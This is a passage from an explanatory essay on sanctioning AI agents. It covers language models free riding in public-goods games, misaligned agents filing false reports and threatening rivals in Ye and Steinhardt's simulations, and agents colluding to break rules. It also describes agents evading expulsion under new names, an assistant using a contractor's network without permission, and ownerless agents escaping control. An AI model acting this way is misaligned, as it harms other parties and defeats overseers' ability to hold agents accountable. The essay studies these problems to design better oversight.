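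It can also be hard to tell which agent took an action. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

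A platform can still lock out an agent that has no memory, shame or property, because the lock works whether or not the agent understands it. But an agent that can return under a new name escapes the lock. In the token game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by cheating once. If it can rejoin in the next round under a new name for a fee of 1 token, expulsion takes away only 1 of the 12. The fee must be above 12 to deter cheating, or above 24 if the group catches only half the cheats. The group could instead pay newcomers 3 tokens less in each of their first ten rounds, which makes a new name cost 30 tokens, but honest newcomers would lose the same amount.

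### Language models in the public-goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Gürerk's experiment with language models in place of people. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose whether to join the group whose members could reward and punish each other, and how many of its 20 tokens to contribute.

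| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
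| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In one round o1-mini explained that it would contribute nothing because nobody in its group could punish it. The more cooperative models mostly used rewards, which only move a token from one player to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. Since the agents chose their own group, the experiment can't show whether the threat of sanctions made anyone contribute. An Alignment Forum post about the research, also called *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adds that reasoning models seemed quick to give up on cooperation after someone punished them.

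Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested punishment more directly by running the same four-player game with and without it. Among people, the option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. Among six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, as some players in Athens and Muscat did, but apparently not out of revenge. Two of the three did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished, and at every size, being punished had almost no link to punishing others in the next round. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead.

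Reasoning models may also leave punishment to others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 free rode on both contributions and punishment. It cooperated in 20% of public-goods games, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, and was less willing to pay to punish a cheat.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the contrast between reasoning and other models may not have lasted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that more recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. This is little evidence of how they would behave with partners they expect to meet again. Models from different developers also behave very differently. Teo cites a 2026 comparison of 25 models in which the most cooperative cooperated 48 times as often as the least. A rule that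 works on one company's agents may therefore fail when another company's agents join.

### When the cheats are also the accusers

Most platforms can't watch every agent, so they may ask agents to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings, where agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and half the agents were misaligned. The researchers made some of the misaligned agents by training a model on bad advice or insecure code, unrelated to the tasks or to reporting. They made others by instructing a model to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or direct orders to misuse the reporting system.

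Under the simplest rule, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The agents misaligned by the bad training broke the rules more often than the others, and in advertising and chatbots they also filed many false reports. The platform removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Some of the misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, and a few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals.

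In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those who overfish. A reporting system is therefore safer where the offence also harms the accuser, as water theft harmed neighbouring farmers on a Spanish canal.

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules. In the table, a score of 1 means that a rule separated violators from honest agents no better than removing agents at random. The middle columns are for agents with the bad training, and the last column gives each rule's worst score across all 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent.

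| What the platform does with a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Has a small AI model check it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Checks it, and removes the accuser if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weighs it by the accuser's record before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
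| Does the same, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false accusers sounds fair, but among chatbots it did worse than chance because honest agents also make mistakes. The last two rules give each agent a reliability score instead. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones scores

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*)

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the scores of everyone who has reported the same agent and checks the accusation only if the total reaches 2/3. An agent with 10 confirmed and 20 rejected reports scores 0.36, so two agents like it can trigger a check. The last rule replaces *f* with a penalty that grows with each false report, for example 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*). The same agent then scores about 0.02, and it would take 36 like it to trigger a check. An honest agent with 10 confirmed reports and one mistake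 scores 0.75, so the platform still checks its accusations immediately. Unlike the rising fines in some village commons, this penalty reduces the offender's credibility and lets it keep working.

The rule with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, though removing false accusers worked better against some agents told to flood the system. These results are encouraging, but every simulation used a fixed set of agents, so none could return under a new name. An agent that could do so would regain its starting score of 2/3 after every false report. A clever agent might also learn to fool the small model that checks the reports, a possibility the researchers did not test.

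### Restrictions with a public record

Johnson proposes graduated sanctions for agents that write and review entries in a shared knowledge base. An offender first gets a warning, and repeat offences lead to limits on how often it can contribute, then suspension, then a ban. The platform enforces each step, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's memory, and it keeps a record that the agent and its owner can look up. Serious cases go to the owner, who may remember them even if the agent does not. An agent that makes random errors is quarantined for a limited time so that its owner can repair it, while one whose errors follow a pattern is treated as an adversary.

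Newcomers have little voting weight and can't review other agents' work, so an offender that takes a new name loses its privileges for a while. Johnson protects against false accusations by charging agents for failed challenges and limiting how many each can make.

Collusion is a harder problem. Agents can't see one another's votes until voting ends, but they gain reputation by voting with the winning side, so a group that colludes to win a few votes also gains influence over later ones. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake without colluding. If three independent reviewers each wrongly condemn an innocent agent 10% of the time, all three will be wrong together in one case in a thousand. If they always agree because they share a model, all three will be wrong in one case in ten.

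In a simulation with 100 agents under heavy attack, 81% of the entries that Johnson's system accepted were good, compared with 74% under simple majority voting. But the simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work.

### Number plates and companies run by AI

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want to tie each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. The owner would register the agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that works like a car's number plate. It would not reveal the owner's name, but someone harmed by the agent could ask the registry to trace the owner. A shop might not ask for an identifier, while a bank might ask for one and also want to know what the owner had authorised the agent to do. The registry would have to track copies and mergers of agents, and handle agents that last 20 milliseconds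 as well as those that last 20 years. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also argues for registering agents, and Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, adds that somebody must make sure there is money to settle disputes.

Renaming an agent achieves little if the sanction follows its owner, although an owner can hide behind a new company. Registration also exposes one kind of collusion, because a platform can treat ten accusers with the same owner as one accuser. It helps less with false accusations, because a registry can show whose agent was present but not whether the agent did what the accuser says. An agent that breaks into a network also has no reason to disclose its registration.

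Arbel and colleagues doubt that punishing owners is enough, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts with a secure digital certificate, and pay damages. Its AI managers would then have something to lose, and a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Argentina's president has proposed a similar law.

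If an AI agent had its own company, a fine could take the company's assets, but the owners might use the company to avoid paying for harm themselves. If the agent expects to gain 100 from a fraud and its company holds only 10, the threat of bankruptcy won't deter it. The company would need enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could do. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that for two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law.

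### Outlaws without owners

Some agents may have no owner to find. Leibo and colleagues describe one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is out of reach. A maritime court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the people it has harmed.

Their fallback is a digital version of outlawry. Like an Icelandic outlaw, a condemned agent would lose the protection of the law. The authorities would cancel its registration, other agents would have to refuse it service or risk being sanctioned themselves, and anyone might be free to seize its assets. The companies that supply the most capable models could check a list of outlaws before serving a customer. There are few such companies, so this would be easier to organise than a boycott by thousands of farmers.

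However, an outlawed agent that runs on a downloaded model doesn't need those companies. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent without access to banks may turn to cryptocurrency. It could also copy itself and send the copy back under a new name. Leibo and colleagues propose recording which agent each copy came from, so that the copy inherits the original's reputation, but the system would have no record of copies made outside it.

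False accusations are especially dangerous here because accusers who can seize an outlaw's assets have a reason to invent offences, and several could agree on a story and split the assets. An agent without an owner may have nobody to speak for it at a hearing. The court would need to appoint a defender and prevent accusers from receiving more than they had lost.

### Norms among violators

All these proposals need someone to report an offender or refuse to deal with it, and a group of offenders can have norms against doing either. Hadfield and Weingast's account of coordinated punishment, on which the Knight essay draws, applies whether the punished act is theft or informing on a thief. METR reported in August 2026 that many agents in an OpenAI evaluation had cooperated to break rules the previous month. Agents that can coordinate this way could also shun or falsely accuse any agent that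 tried to report them.

Suppose 100 agents know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they all run on the same model and always make the same choice, that chance is 2%. A shared norm of silence can have much the same effect on agents that run on different models.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that an offender's supervisors and peers could face milder sanctions if they failed to monitor it. This would give them a reason to watch one another but also, as in an English tithing, a reason to hide what they find. It would help to protect agents that report their own group, and to use monitors that run on a different model and gain nothing from the group's success. A platform could also reward informers, as the British Crown did with pirates, but an agent that owns nothing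 has no use for money, so the reward would have to help it with its task, as extra computing time would. The platform would have to check reports carefully, because agents could earn the reward by inventing offences.
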